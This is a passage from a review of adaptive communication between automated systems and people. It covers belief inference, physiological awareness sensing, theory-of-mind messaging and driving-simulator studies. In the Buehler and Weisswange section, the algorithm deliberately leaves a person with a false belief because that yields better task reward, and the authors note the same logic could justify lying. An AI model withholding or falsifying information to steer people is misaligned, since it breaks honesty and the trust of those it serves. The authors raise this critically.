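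Averages across studies are less encouraging. Rajabiyazdi, in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, pooled ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. This is roughly what one would expect if disclosure helps some people in some tasks and hinders others, or if it has very little effect. The three levels classify messages but don't provide a way to choose between them, so a system that adapts needs an estimate of the particular person.

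### Estimating awareness from what the person could have seen

A machine can estimate what a person knows by working out what they have seen. Kolb, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring World Belief States in Dynamic Real-World Environments*, built a robot that follows a person around a house and estimates where they think household objects are. The robot keeps two maps, which start out identical. The first records where the robot has observed each object, and the second records where the person presumably believes each object is. When the robot sees the person, it estimates which way they are facing from their hips and shoulders, since head direction is hard to read across a room. It then works out which objects are in their field of view with no wall in the way, and copies the positions of those objects from the first map to the second. If the robot loses sight of the person, it assumes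 they took a direct path and saw whatever was visible along it.

Kolb and colleagues tested this in a simulated house. The simulated person left it tidy, somebody moved most of the objects, and the person returned and walked through the rooms for about a minute with the robot following. To score the second map, the researchers matched its objects to those in the person's memory and measured the distance between their positions. The average error was about 0.36 metres per object. Giving the robot perfect object detection and perfect knowledge of the person's movements made no real difference, so faulty vision was not the main cause of the error. Some of the error came from the simulator, which produced errors of up to 0.25 metres even when nothing in the house had moved.

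An average of 0.36 metres would be good enough to tell a person which worktop the knife is on. But the result assumes that the simulated person noticed everything in view and remembered it correctly. Real people don't, and this method would record a cyclist as seen even if the driver had looked without noticing. Kolb and colleagues also ran the system on a real robot, but they didn't measure its accuracy against a real person's knowledge, and they note that nobody has yet collected the data needed for such a test. For now, the method is better at establishing what somebody can't know than what they do know. For example, if the van hid the cyclist from the driver's seat, the driver is almost certainly unaware of the cyclist.

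The robot then has to decide which of the person's mistaken beliefs are worth correcting. Kolb and colleagues gave a language model a list of the objects the person was wrong about, together with an activity such as cooking, and asked which objects were relevant. When the model processed the whole list at once, it picked out 86% of the relevant objects, but only 56% of its picks were relevant. Processing each object separately raised that share to 77%, but the model then found only 41% of the relevant objects.

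Kolb and colleagues prefer the second method because they expect people to dislike irrelevant reminders. Whether it is better depends on how serious a missed object is compared with an extra message. Suppose there are 100 relevant objects, and the robot receives a penalty of 10 for each one it fails to mention and 2 for each message it sends. The first method misses 14 objects and sends about 154 messages, for a total penalty of about 447. The second misses 59 and sends about 53, for about 696. If the penalty for a missed object is only 3, the second method does better, with a total of about 283 against 349 for the first. So the second method can suit a kitchen robot, but a car with the same detection rates probably needs the first.

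### Estimating awareness from the body

A car can use measurements from the driver as well as lines of sight. *Physiological sensing for situational awareness* (Sekkati, Lam and colleagues, 2026) reviews attempts to estimate awareness continuously from eye movements, pupil size, brain activity recorded at the scalp, heart rate and skin conductance. Eye movements and brain activity change within a fraction of a second and are most closely tied to perception. Heart rate and skin conductance change more slowly and mostly follow workload and stress.

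The review draws on an earlier review of 25 studies, in which eye measures were the most reliably associated with direct tests of awareness. Even these often fail to correlate with SAGAT scores. Brain recordings looked promising, but few studies had used them, and the results for heart and skin signals were mixed. A driver's heart rate may rise because they are working hard to understand a junction, or because they are late for work. Combining several signals gives better estimates than using any one alone, since an error in one may not appear in the others.

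Applying these estimates to new people is a serious problem. Responses vary considerably between people and with the equipment, and most of the datasets contain fewer than 30 people, recorded briefly in a laboratory. A model can easily learn the habits of those particular people, so its accuracy figure means little for a new driver unless it was tested on people absent from its training data. Researchers also have few correct answers to train on, because tests such as SAGAT interrupt the task to collect them.

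Sekkati and colleagues describe some partial remedies. A model can first learn general patterns from large amounts of unlabelled recordings, so that it needs fewer test answers later, and then adjust to a new person from a few examples. To handle the remaining errors, they advise designers to treat the estimate as a probability rather than a fact, combine several kinds of signal, and make changes gradual and reversible. A system that wrongly infers that a driver is unaware produces needless alerts, which the driver may start to ignore, while one that wrongly infers that the driver is aware fails to alert the driver when it should. A gradual response limits both kinds of harm. For example, slightly brightening an icon does little harm if the driver has already seen the cyclist.

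Monitoring poses a privacy risk even when the estimates are right, because these recordings contain sensitive information about a person's health and state of mind. Sekkati and colleagues recommend federated learning, in which several institutions train a shared model without exchanging their raw recordings, along with encryption and techniques that prevent anyone from recovering an individual's data from the model. These measures protect the recordings during training, but they don't determine who may see a car's estimate that its driver was inattentive at a particular time, which an insurer or an employer might well want to know. A designer can avoid part of the problem by measuring less, for example by using only the direction of the head and discarding that data after a few seconds, but this makes the estimate worse.

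### Inferring beliefs from actions

What people do is also evidence of what they know. If someone walks confidently towards a locked door, they probably think it is open. *Theory of Mind based Communication for Human Agent Cooperation* (Buehler and Weisswange, 2020) presents a method that uses such inferences to decide when to speak. In psychology, theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs and intentions to others.

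The method starts with a model of the person, whose beliefs b are a set of probabilities over the possible states of the world. When the person observes something, these probabilities change according to Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The person then tends to choose the action that looks best given those beliefs:

p(a | b) ∝ exp(τ Q(b, a)).

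Here Q(b, a) is the total future reward that a person with beliefs b would expect from action a, and the symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The number τ sets how consistently the person picks the best action. A low value allows for slips and poor planning. The machine, which can see the action but not the beliefs, runs the model backwards:

p(b | a) ∝ p(a | b) × p(b).

Take the driver who is watching the road and has a 0.1 chance of being unaware of the cyclist, so that silence is better. The driver now moves a foot to the accelerator. Suppose that an unaware driver would do this with probability 0.9 and an aware one with probability 0.2. The chance that the driver is unaware rises to

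(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 1/3.

The expected loss from staying silent is now 3.3, compared with 2 from speaking, so the car should speak even though the camera reading hasn't changed.

To choose a message, the machine simulates what would follow from each one. The message changes the person's beliefs, the new beliefs change the person's actions, and the actions change the outcome. The machine's reward is the person's own reward plus a negative term for each message:

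R(machine) = R(person) + R(communication).

It picks the message, or the silence, with the highest expected total over the steps ahead.

Buehler and Weisswange illustrated the method with a simulated person who walks through a small maze to one of two possible goals. Each move carries a penalty of 1 and each message a penalty of 1.5. The person may be wrong about their own position, the location of the goal, or whether a door is open. In one case, the person wrongly believes the door is open and turns towards it. The machine infers this belief from the turn and reports that the door is closed, which saves the person a wasted trip. A system that only compared the person's path with the best path would also detect a mistake, but couldn't determine whether it concerned the door or the goal. It could only issue a general warning or dictate the next move.

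In another case, the machine stays silent even though the person is on the wrong path. The person doesn't know about the closed door but will see it at the next step, so a message would carry a penalty of 1.5 and gain nothing. It would be like a passenger pointing out a red light just as the driver brakes for it.

In the third, more troubling case, the person is wrong about the goal and knows nothing about the door, which is closed. If the machine corrected the mistake about the goal, the person would sensibly go and check the door, and would lose time. So the machine leaves the person with the false belief, which produces better behaviour. Buehler and Weisswange observe that the same reasoning could justify telling the person something untrue, and warn that this could damage trust and is ethically controversial. The problem arises because the reward counts only moves and messages. A designer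 who wants the person to understand the situation, perhaps because the person may have to take over later, has to add that to the reward.

### A test in a sushi kitchen

Buehler, Adamy and Weisswange tested the method with people in 2021. Fourteen participants each worked with a robot arm to make sushi from orders on a large screen, pressing physical buttons to cut, cook and stack ingredients. There were six recipes, some of the fish looked similar, and an order took about 15 actions. Participants wore glasses that tracked their gaze. The system could display a recipe or highlight a location, such as the robot's hand, and it gave each message the same penalty as one and a half actions.

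The algorithm was too slow to run live. The task had about 8 × 10¹⁶ possible states, and the program needed about eight seconds for each step, whereas people acted about every two seconds. The paper's first author therefore triggered the messages by hand, using the same principles and information.

Each participant worked once with the messages and once without, in random order. Participants improved a lot with practice, so the researchers compared the gains between the first and second trials in each order. The messages reduced errors significantly (p = 0.014), and participants recovered sooner from mistaken beliefs. The researchers attributed 481 of the study's 587 errors to gaps in awareness. Ten of the 14 participants rated the messages as moderately or highly acceptable.

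This is good evidence that well-chosen messages help people in a confusing task, but a trained human chose these messages. When Buehler and colleagues later ran the algorithm on the recordings, it chose a similar message at about the same time for 74% of the human's messages, and it would have communicated more often than the human did. Nobody has shown from these data that participants would have welcomed the additional messages or benefited from them.

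Buehler and colleagues also used the recordings of the unassisted trials to compare the algorithm with two simpler rules. One proposed the next few actions after each error. The other sent a message whenever the person's estimated belief was false or uncertain, whether or not it mattered at the time. The algorithm could have prevented more errors than either rule, with fewer needless messages. Part of its lead over the first rule came from the researchers' assumption that supplying missing information would prevent every remaining error in a sequence, while proposing actions would prevent only the next one. The comparison with the second rule is fairer because that rule and the algorithm both supply information and get the same credit for it. This comparison supports the idea that a system should check whether a mistaken belief matters before correcting it.

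In a later thesis, the same researcher introduced a more efficient approximate way to infer beliefs (Bühler, 2022). Speed matters because a correct message is useless to a driver if it arrives eight seconds late.

### GOMA: messages that change the plan

Predicting how a sentence will affect a whole task is difficult. *GOMA* (Goal-Oriented Mental Alignment; Ying, Jha and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a simpler prediction of how much the sentence would change what the person does next. The method aims to remove only those differences between two agents' beliefs that affect their plans.

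At each moment the assistant goes through the following steps.

1. It updates its own probabilities about the world from its observations and from anything the person has said.
2. It infers the person's goal from their actions and messages, unless it already has the goal.
3. It generates a sample of beliefs the person might hold, given what they could have observed and heard.
4. It lists the facts that it holds with high certainty, and the facts that the person probably holds with high certainty.
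5. For each fact it could share, it runs a planner twice, once with the person's estimated beliefs as they are and once with the fact added. For each fact it could ask about, it does the same with its own beliefs.
6. It sends the message with the highest score, or stays silent if no score is above zero.

The score for sharing a fact s is

score(share s) = KL(person's plan with s ‖ person's plan without s) − C,

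where C is the cost of communicating. A plan here is a set of probabilities over possible next actions. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities P is from another, Q: the sum of P × ln(P/Q) over all the actions. It is zero when the two are identical. The score for a request has the same form but uses the assistant's own plan, with and without the fact it might learn. Silence scores zero.

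Suppose a person setting the table is 90% likely to look for plates in the fridge and 10% likely to look on the coffee table, where the plates actually are. If the assistant reports where the plates are, the probabilities switch to 10% and 90%. The divergence is 0.9 × ln 9 + 0.1 × ln(1/9), or about 1.76. With a communication cost of 0.5, the message scores 1.26 and the assistant sends it. Reporting the location of a salmon that nobody needs would not change the plan, so the divergence would be zero and the score −0.5.

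GOMA covers requests as well as reports, so it supports both pushing information (offering it before anyone asks) and pulling it (asking for it). This puts part of the two-way transparency scheme into practice, because the machine uses the person's knowledge in its plan.

Ying and colleagues tested GOMA in two simulated settings. The first was a cooking game in which the assistant and a simulated person worked in separate rooms, couldn't see each other's progress, and lost points if hot food went cold. With GOMA, the pair finished in about 47 steps on average, 45% faster than the simulated person working alone. Their combined penalty for steps, messages and cold food was 58.1, compared with 65.1 for a pair that exchanged no messages. The penalty was highest, at 72.0, when the assistant reported every finished subtask and asked about progress at regular intervals.

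The second setting was a household simulator, in which the pair fetched objects for tasks such as loading a dishwasher. With GOMA, the pair was 56% faster than one person alone in 25 simulated scenarios. Ying and colleagues also compared GOMA with an assistant that mentioned random objects the person didn't know about, and with CoELA, an assistant that used a language model. CoELA tended to announce its own progress, such as having found a fork, and didn't mention things it had seen that the person was looking for. CoELA dates from 2023, so this result doesn't show what current language models can do.

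Twelve real people then used each assistant in turn. GOMA again produced the largest gain in speed and received the best ratings. The assistant that mentioned random objects had done slightly better than silence with simulated people, because it occasionally mentioned something useful. With real people it did no better than silence, because they stopped paying attention to it, whereas the simulated people had read the tenth irrelevant message as carefully as the first. This suggests that the constant penalty per message used in all of these methods is too low for a system that sends many messages, and that tests on simulated people will tend to favour such systems.

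The score is also limited because it measures how much a message changes the plan but not how much the change matters. A message that moves a driver from one route to another of the same length could score as highly as one that stops the driver from hitting a cyclist. This made little difference in the household tasks, because a wasted trip to the fridge is about as bad as any other. On a road, some mistakes do far more harm than others, so a car would need to weigh each change of plan by its consequences, as Buehler and Weisswange's method does.

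GOMA and the sushi system also both assume that a message has been received once it is sent, which leaves out the last step of the loop. Some of the sushi participants said afterwards that they hadn't understood some of the signals. Both methods also assume that the machine's information is correct. If a car has misread a van as empty, GOMA's formula would favour passing the mistake on whenever it would change the driver's plan, and the driver and the car would then have the same wrong information.

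### Systems that become harder to predict

Klein and colleagues argued that a partner has to be reasonably predictable. A system that keeps changing its messages may be less so. Andriella, Falcone and Rossi (2024) warn in *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* that adaptation can make a robot harder to understand and predict, and so affect people's trust in it.

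The fewer unnecessary messages a system sends, the less a driver can learn from its silence. If a car chimes for every cyclist it detects, a supervising driver who sees a cyclist and hears no chime knows that the car has missed it. If the car chimes only when the driver seems unaware, silence could mean either that the car hasn't detected the cyclist or that it has and its software estimates that the driver has too. The driver can't tell which, and needs to brake only if the car has missed the cyclist.

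Andriella and colleagues propose that the robot should model the user's beliefs and intentions and give the reasons for its help. They tested this at a public fair, where 56 people played a memory game with a robot that offered hints. In one condition, the robot inferred the player's strategy from earlier moves, chose hints to fit it, and explained them, for instance by reminding the player that they had already seen a card several times. In the other, the robot adapted its level of help but did none of this. Players with the first robot performed better, accepted more hints, and rated it as better at adapting to them and recognising their intentions. The result supports the combined approach, but it can't show how much the explanations contributed, because the hints also fit the player better. It also can't show whether adaptation makes a robot harder to predict, since both robots adapted.

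A display that always shows every detected object, with only the interruptions adapting, would probably help the supervising driver more than explanations would. The driver could check the display to find out what a silence means. Sekkati and colleagues similarly recommend, in general terms, that people should be able to see when a system has changed its behaviour and why.

### Messages that change what the system measures

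So far, estimating the person's state and choosing a message have been separate steps, but a message also changes the behaviour the system uses for its next estimate. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (Feng, October 2026) examines this problem in cars that can hold conversations, remember past trips and pursue goals. In its central example, a car approaches unfamiliar roadworks while its driver on call is watching a film. The car asks the driver to pause the film and look ahead. The driver glances at the road and says they are ready. Both responses look like evidence of readiness, but the driver may only have done what the car asked.

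An example with invented numbers illustrates how much this matters. Suppose the driver has an even chance of understanding which lane is closed. Without prompting, a driver who understands glances ahead 60% of the time, and one who doesn't glances ahead 10% of the time. An unprompted glance then raises the chance that the driver understands from 50% to 86%. Suppose that after a request to look, the figures are 95% and 90%, because nearly everybody complies. A glance then raises the chance only to 51%. A gaze model trained on unprompted drivers would still estimate 86%, which would be far too high just as the car was deciding whether to hand over control.

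Feng thinks existing models of drivers may still be useful. Retraining a model with the car's recent messages as an input may be enough, and sometimes adjusting its probabilities will do. The car can also ask a question that is harder to answer by just following a prompt, such as which lane is open. If a driver who understands the situation answers correctly 90% of the time and a driver who guesses between two lanes is right half the time, a correct answer raises the chance that the driver understands to 64%. A correct answer is better evidence than the prompted glance, but it still leaves considerable doubt, and answering takes time and attention that the driver may need for the takeover. Feng therefore argues that the car should ask a question only if the answer is likely to improve the driving decision enough to justify that time and attention.

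Research data can also make prompts look more effective than they are. If a car tends to prompt drivers when the road is easy, or prompts those who usually respond, then prompted drivers will do better afterwards even if the prompts have no effect. Feng recommends that researchers assign messages at random in simulators and record the rule behind each message and each decision to stay silent. They should also test a model on new drivers and on ways of interacting that were absent from its training data. They should measure whether drivers understand the situation and can perform the required action in time, not how engaged they appear.

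Conversation can also lead drivers to transfer trust from one of the car's abilities to another. The same voice may recommend restaurants, explain hazards and ask the driver to take over, and a driver who has had good restaurant advice might rely too heavily on the car's steering. Feng presents this as a possibility to investigate, and proposes experiments that vary the quality of the advice and the driving separately. Memory raises a similar problem. A car may store its driver's preference for brisk overtaking, but that preference doesn't show that the driver is alert tonight. The driver's expectations of the car may also be out of date if a software update has changed what it can do.

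Feng's other main proposal is to plan the conversation and the driving together. Before the car asks a question, its planner should work out how long it can wait for an answer, what the car will do in the meantime, and what it will do if the answer is unclear or never comes. At the roadworks, the car might slow down before asking, so that it still has room to stop if the driver says nothing. The paper synthesizes earlier research and reports no new experiment, so it doesn't test whether joint planning works better than separate planning. Feng specifies a comparison that would settle this. It would give both approaches the same sensors and the same amount of time, and count unnecessary interruptions, missed chances to prepare the driver, and failures of control that follow a confident but wrong estimate of the driver's readiness.

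## Simulator experiments with people who drive or must take over

In a simulator, researchers can make a car fail to detect a pedestrian without putting anyone at risk. They can also test a message's effect directly by giving it to only some drivers. Simulators are especially useful for studying silent failures, in which the automation misses a hazard and gives no warning, so a supervising driver has to catch the failure.

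### A display that exposes what the car has missed

Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested whether information on the windscreen helps drivers catch silent failures. Forty-eight drivers aged 23 to 42, all familiar with driver-assistance systems, supervised a Level 2 car through a simulated city. Each driver had one of four displays for the whole drive:

- **Detections.** The car drew a labelled box around each object it had detected, in blue for pedestrians, red for vehicles and obstacles, and yellow for signs and traffic lights.
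- **Planned path.** A green line showed where the car meant to go over the next three to five seconds, with a shaded area for its stopping margin.
- **Both** the boxes and the line.
- **Neither.**

Half of the drivers in each group drove by day and half at night.

None of the displays included a warning, but they could still reveal a failure. If a pedestrian steps off the kerb and no box appears around them, the driver can infer that the car hasn't detected them and probably won't brake. On the display of the planned path, the driver would see a green line running straight through the pedestrian. The driver still has to notice the pedestrian to realise that a box is missing. A missing box also doesn't help while a pedestrian is hidden behind a van, because a car that is working properly wouldn't draw one there either.

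Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three of them, the hazard was in plain view: a pedestrian crossing against a red light, a parked car pulling out, and roadworks. In the other three, an object hid the hazard at first, such as an advertising board in front of a pedestrian. The hazard, or the object hiding it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover when the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake more than a tenth of the way down. After each failure, the drivers rated their awareness on the SART scale, as well as their trust and how safe they felt.

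Drivers who saw only the detections rated their own awareness highest, 0.61 points above drivers with no display and 0.45 points above drivers with both kinds of information. The average rating was 5.2. Wang and colleagues suggest that the combined display cluttered the view or overloaded the drivers. That is plausible, but each display group had only twelve drivers, so the ranking could easily change in a larger experiment.

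Trust followed a different pattern. Compared with no display, the planned path raised trust by about 16 points and the combined display by about 21 (the average trust score was 46). Wang and colleagues conclude that showing the planned manoeuvre is important for building confidence. However, the car failed six times in every group, so drivers who saw its planned path trusted it more even though it was no more reliable. The extra trust would be an improvement only if the other drivers had trusted the car too little, and the experiment didn't test that. For a supervising driver, a display that raises awareness without raising trust may well be safer than one that raises both.

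The displays had no significant effect on whether drivers took over in time. Drivers did so in 186 (about 85%) of the 218 events in the paper's summary, although six failures for each of 48 drivers would make 288 events. Light and visibility mattered far more. With the other factors in the statistical model held constant, the odds of a successful takeover were about fifteen times higher by day than at night, and about nine times higher when the hazard was in plain view. Drivers also took over about 0.6 seconds earlier by day and about a second earlier when the hazard was visible.

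The displays may still be useful, because Wang and colleagues calculated that their experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect of the display. They also cite an earlier experiment by Jung, Labriola and Baek, in which projecting a Level 2 car's planned path on the windscreen improved responses to silent failures.

A good takeover also requires more than taking over in time. *ELI*, a paper on a conversational interface for drivers, notes that drivers may respond quickly without understanding the traffic around them. Wang and colleagues paused the simulator at each takeover and did not analyse the driving that followed. Their failures may also have been easier to catch because the drivers had practised on one silent failure and then met six in a single drive. They had good reason to watch for the next one, whereas a driver whose car has worked perfectly for a year has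 much less reason to check the boxes.

### What the mediation model can establish

Wang and colleagues argue that the displays helped indirectly, by raising awareness, which in turn made a successful takeover more likely. They tested this with a mediation model, which divides the effect of a display into two parts. The indirect effect passes through awareness and is the product of two estimates: how much the display raises awareness (a), and how much a unit of awareness raises takeover success (b). The direct effect is whatever remains once the model has taken awareness into account. For the detections display, a was 0.840 and b was 0.512, so the indirect effect was

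0.840 × 0.512 ≈ 0.43.

The sum of the two parts is the model's estimate of the display's overall effect on takeover success. The figures are on the model's scale and are not percentages.

| Display, compared with none | Indirect effect, through awareness | Direct effect | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detections | 0.431 | 0.009 | 0.440 |
| Planned path | 0.327 | −0.342 | −0.015 |
| Both | 0.209 | −0.018 | 0.191 |

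All three indirect effects were statistically significant, and none of the direct effects were. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that the displays increased takeover success mainly by improving awareness. But for the planned-path display, the positive indirect effect and the direct effect add up to practically zero. The model therefore estimates that drivers with this display were no more likely to take over in time than drivers without one.

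A mediation model can show that the data are consistent with a chain of causes and estimate how strong each link would be if the chain were real. The evidence for the first link here is fairly good because the researchers decided which drivers saw which display, so a difference in ratings between the groups is probably due to the displays or to chance. The evidence for the second link is weaker because the researchers didn't assign drivers to be more or less aware, so the estimated benefit of awareness may include some of the benefit of driving skill.

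Another problem is that drivers rated their awareness after each event, when they knew whether they had avoided the hazard, so success may have raised the ratings. If it did, and if a display also made drivers feel better informed without changing what they did, the ratings would rise with both the display and success. The model would then produce a positive indirect effect and a negative direct effect that cancelled it out. The results for the planned path follow this pattern. The results for the detections display fit the researchers' explanation better, because its direct effect is close to zero and its overall estimate is positive.

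Another of their analyses suggests that the relationship between awareness and success differed between displays. The mediation model assumes a single value of b for all displays, so the indirect effects are less certain than they appear. A SAGAT freeze just before the hazard becomes critical would better test the link from awareness to success, because the drivers couldn't yet know the outcome.

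Wang and colleagues also recorded brain activity. Higher awareness ratings were associated with weaker alpha waves over the back of the head, a common sign of visual attention. The researchers suggest that a car might one day use such a signal to adapt its display. However, the relationship was weak, because the full statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation in alpha power.

They also recommend displays that adapt to conditions such as darkness because, they say, drivers were more vigilant at night. In their discussion they describe awareness as higher at night, but their figures show it was slightly lower, as was trust. More importantly, a car has reason to switch displays only if the best one by day differs from the best one at night, and they did not test this because their groups were small.

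### Learning to race from a car that explains itself

How displays compare also depends on what the driver is trying to achieve. In *Effects of Multimodal Explanations for Autonomous Driving*, Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024) asked 41 people to learn to drive a racing circuit by watching an automated car do it. The participants had held ordinary driving licences for at least five years but had never learned to race. They sat in a full-motion simulator of Thunderhill Raceway in California.

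Racing drivers try to follow the "racing line", the path that keeps their speed highest through the bends. It often runs along the edge of the track, where ordinary drivers have learned not to go. Each participant first drove a practice lap and then a lap as fast as possible. The automated car then drove them around four times, with explanations on the second and third laps, before they drove another practice lap and another fast one. The explanations totalled about eight minutes and were based on those of four human racing instructors.

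The first of four groups watched without any explanation. The second heard what the car was doing, such as "move the car to the left edge of the track". The third also heard why, such as that moving left would widen the arc of the next turn and preserve momentum. The fourth heard the same reasons, but a green line projected on the track replaced the spoken instructions about position.

| Group | Distance from the racing line, compared with no explanation | Speed and lap time, compared with no explanation | Average workload score after watching |
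|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | – | – | 13.1 |
| Spoken "what" | 0.3 m better | Smaller gains | 14.0 |
| Spoken "what" and "why" | No significant difference | No significant difference | 14.2 |
| Projected line and spoken "why" | 0.3 m better | No significant difference | 11.9 |

The group that heard only what to do moved closer to the racing line but gained less speed. Its top speed improved by 9 miles per hour less than that of the group that watched without an explanation, and its acceleration also improved significantly less. Its lap time improved by about 10 seconds less, although chance could explain that difference (p = 0.08). Kaufman and colleagues think that these participants concentrated on their position because the instructions mentioned nothing else. Whether the spoken instructions were better than silence therefore depended on whether the goal was position or speed.

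The medium also seems to have mattered. Spoken instructions such as "the left edge" didn't specify how far left, so participants had to guess the place on the track, and they complained about this in interviews. Many of those who had only heard the instructions asked for a line on the track. Those who heard both instructions and reasons often felt overwhelmed, whereas those who saw the line did not report this. The workload scores followed the same order, but the differences were not statistically significant. The interview responses seem to go against a well-known theory of attention, which predicts that speech should suit drivers because their eyes are already busy.

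The evidence for the projected line is weaker than it looks, because the main comparisons were with the group that had no explanation. The group that saw the line did significantly better on position than that group, while the group that heard the same content did not. This doesn't show that the line was significantly better than speech, since the two results could be close together on either side of the significance threshold. A direct comparison would need more than the ten or eleven people in each of these groups. No group saw the line without also hearing reasons, so the experiment can't show whether the reasons added anything.

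Participants' own ratings showed very little of this. Trust, confidence and self-rated expertise rose overall, with no significant difference between the groups, and 90% of participants found the coach helpful. Lap times also fell by about 14 seconds on average, but Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of watching from that of practice.

The experiment was about learning, so participants used the information later, when the car was no longer driving itself. A driver who has to act on a message within seconds would probably have even more trouble with a long spoken explanation. Kaufman concludes more broadly that messages should suit the task, the medium and the learner's limits. The results give some support to the first two. Fitting messages to the learner remains a proposal, because each participant received one kind of explanation throughout, whatever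 their ability. Kaufman and colleagues also suggest that drivers learn in stages and need to master position before they can add speed safely. If this is right, a coach might explain position first and speed later, which would be a simple form of adaptation over time.

### When the car asks the driver

Information can also flow from the driver to the car. *Investigating the Effects of Driver-Vehicle Availability in Human-Autonomous Vehicle Teaming (HAVT)* (2025) reports an experiment in which a Level 3 car asked a busy driver for help. Fourteen people edited a work document during a simulated commute on a three-lane highway with construction sites, some of which had workers present. As the car approached each site, it displayed questions about possible dangers, which the driver answered on a touchscreen. If the driver hadn't answered by the time the car was a set distance from the site, the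 car decided how to proceed on its own.

Drivers assessed the surroundings correctly in 93% of their answers, but the car received their input in time in only 64% of cases. If late answers were as accurate as prompt ones, the car got a correct and timely answer to about 60% of its questions (0.93 × 0.64). The drivers evidently had the information but had difficulty getting it to the car while they were busy with something else. Asking earlier might help if the driver could already see the site.

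The experiment had two other conditions. In one, dense fog degraded the car's sensing, and drivers took control 45% of the time. They saw this as helping the car rather than as a failure by the car. In the other, the driver was unavailable and could work without interruption. When asked when they felt most like part of a team, 79% of the drivers named the condition with questions and 57% named the one in which they could work undisturbed, so some people apparently regard being left alone as good teamwork.

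These results are preliminary, and the researchers ran no statistical tests. They reported how well the communication worked, but not whether the answers made the car safer, which would require a comparison with a car that asked nothing. The car did have a fallback for silence, which is the kind of planning Feng recommends, and it needed one because 36% of the answers were missing.

### Fitting the takeover request to the driver

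In one collection of 520 takeovers, drivers on standby needed between 0.7 and 19.8 seconds to resume control. A fixed warning time will therefore be too short for some drivers and too long for others, who may mistake an early request for a false alarm. This makes takeover requests one of the most promising uses of adaptive communication.

However, few studies seem to test adaptive requests directly. Much of the recent work compares several fixed requests and then recommends an adaptive one. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a systematic review, describes research on adaptive warning times as "emerging".

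Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, developed a rule for adapting how much time drivers get to take over. In their experiment, 57 people each took over nine times on a simulated motorway, and the request always came seven seconds before the car would reach a crash ahead. The researchers varied the traffic and the difficulty of a memory task that drivers did before taking over. After each takeover, drivers indicated how much more or less time they would have liked.

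There were no collisions, but most drivers wanted more than seven seconds. Heavier traffic made them feel shorter of time and brake harder. The memory task made takeovers feel riskier, but it didn't significantly change how hard drivers braked or whether they felt they had enough time. Liang and colleagues summarised the preferences in a formula:

preferred warning time = 0.86 × takeover time + 6.14 seconds.

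A driver who needs two seconds to resume control would want about 7.9 seconds of warning, and one who needs five would want about 10.4. Under the proposed rule, which is simpler, the car predicts how long the driver will need and sets the warning time by adding 6.35 seconds if the prediction is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is more. The average gap between the warning time and the drivers' preferences was 13% smaller under this rule than with a fixed seven-second warning.

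No driver experienced the adaptive timing, so this result is about preferences, not takeovers. The comparison also favors the rule, because most drivers wanted more than seven seconds and the rule allows more than seven for anyone who needs longer than 0.65 seconds to respond. A fixed warning of eight or nine seconds might have done nearly as well, without any prediction. The researchers also based the rule's extra seconds on the preferences of drivers in the same experiment, so the rule might fit new drivers less well.

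Liang and colleagues found that takeovers were smoothest and felt safest when drivers had five or six seconds left after resuming control. But since the warning time was always seven seconds,

time left = 7 − takeover time.

The drivers with five or six seconds left were those who had resumed control within one or two seconds. They may have been more alert or more skilled, or faced an easier situation, so the result doesn't show that slower drivers would do as well if the car gave them more time. An earlier study by Li and others did offer drivers different amounts of remaining time, and four seconds was the most popular.

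An adaptive warning time also requires the car to identify the problem early enough. It could work for roadworks on a map or the end of a motorway, but Liang and colleagues accept that it can't help when another vehicle suddenly cuts in. *When there is no rush to take over* (2026) studied these scheduled takeovers with requests that arrived in stages. It supports structured requests that use more than one sense, and recommends developing systems that adapt to individual drivers.

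A system could also change where a takeover request appears. *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025) describes two simulator studies. One, with 37 participants, used warning times of 4, 8 and 12 seconds. The other, with 29 participants, compared requests on the windscreen, in the driver's line of sight, with requests on a tablet beside the steering wheel. In both, drivers were busy with tasks such as entering a destination.

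In the display study, the researchers used eye-tracking data to sort participants into two groups. The 14 who looked more at the road responded equally fast to either display, in about 2.75 seconds. The 15 who looked less at the road took 2.45 seconds with the windscreen and 2.81 with the tablet. They also missed 14 requests, 12 of them on the tablet, while the other group missed four.

Gomaa and colleagues use results like these to argue for displays that adapt to the driver and the situation. They suggest, for example, using the windscreen for non-hazardous takeovers in complex surroundings and the tablet for hazardous ones in simple surroundings. But the difference between the two groups doesn't support switching displays. The windscreen was better for one group and no worse for the other, so always using it would work as well as choosing a display based on the driver's group. The groups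 are also uncertain, because the computer formed them after the experiment and the separation between them was weak.

Adapting a message to the driver is worthwhile only if different drivers need different messages, or if a message that helps one driver annoys or harms another. Wright and colleagues found something like this among the complacency-prone participants in their convoy experiments. The takeover studies show that drivers differ in response speed and preferences, but not yet that these differences make an adaptive takeover request better than the best fixed one.

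A direct test of adaptive takeover requests would need at least three groups of drivers. The first would receive the best fixed request researchers could find, and the second would receive requests adapted to each driver's state. Each driver in the third group would receive the timings and displays the system had chosen for a driver in the second. Because the second and third groups would get the same mixture of requests, researchers could attribute safer takeovers in the second group than in the third to the match between request and driver.

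## Simulator experiments with passengers of self-driving cars

Passengers in a Level 4 car never have to take over, so researchers can't judge a message by how well people steer or brake after hearing it. Instead, they ask passengers whether they trusted the car, felt comfortable or found the message annoying. The answers don't show whether the message helped passengers understand the traffic better.

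### Explaining before the car acts

Du, Haspiel and colleagues (2019), in *Look Who's Talking Now*, tested whether a self-driving car should explain its actions before or after taking them. At the University of Michigan, 32 people each took four simulated rides of six to eight minutes. Every ride included three surprises, such as an approaching police car or a sudden change of route. On one ride the car explained nothing. On another it gave an explanation seven seconds before acting ("Oversized vehicle blocking roadway. Slowing down."), and on another it did so within a second afterwards. On the remaining ride it explained what it proposed to do and then asked for permission.

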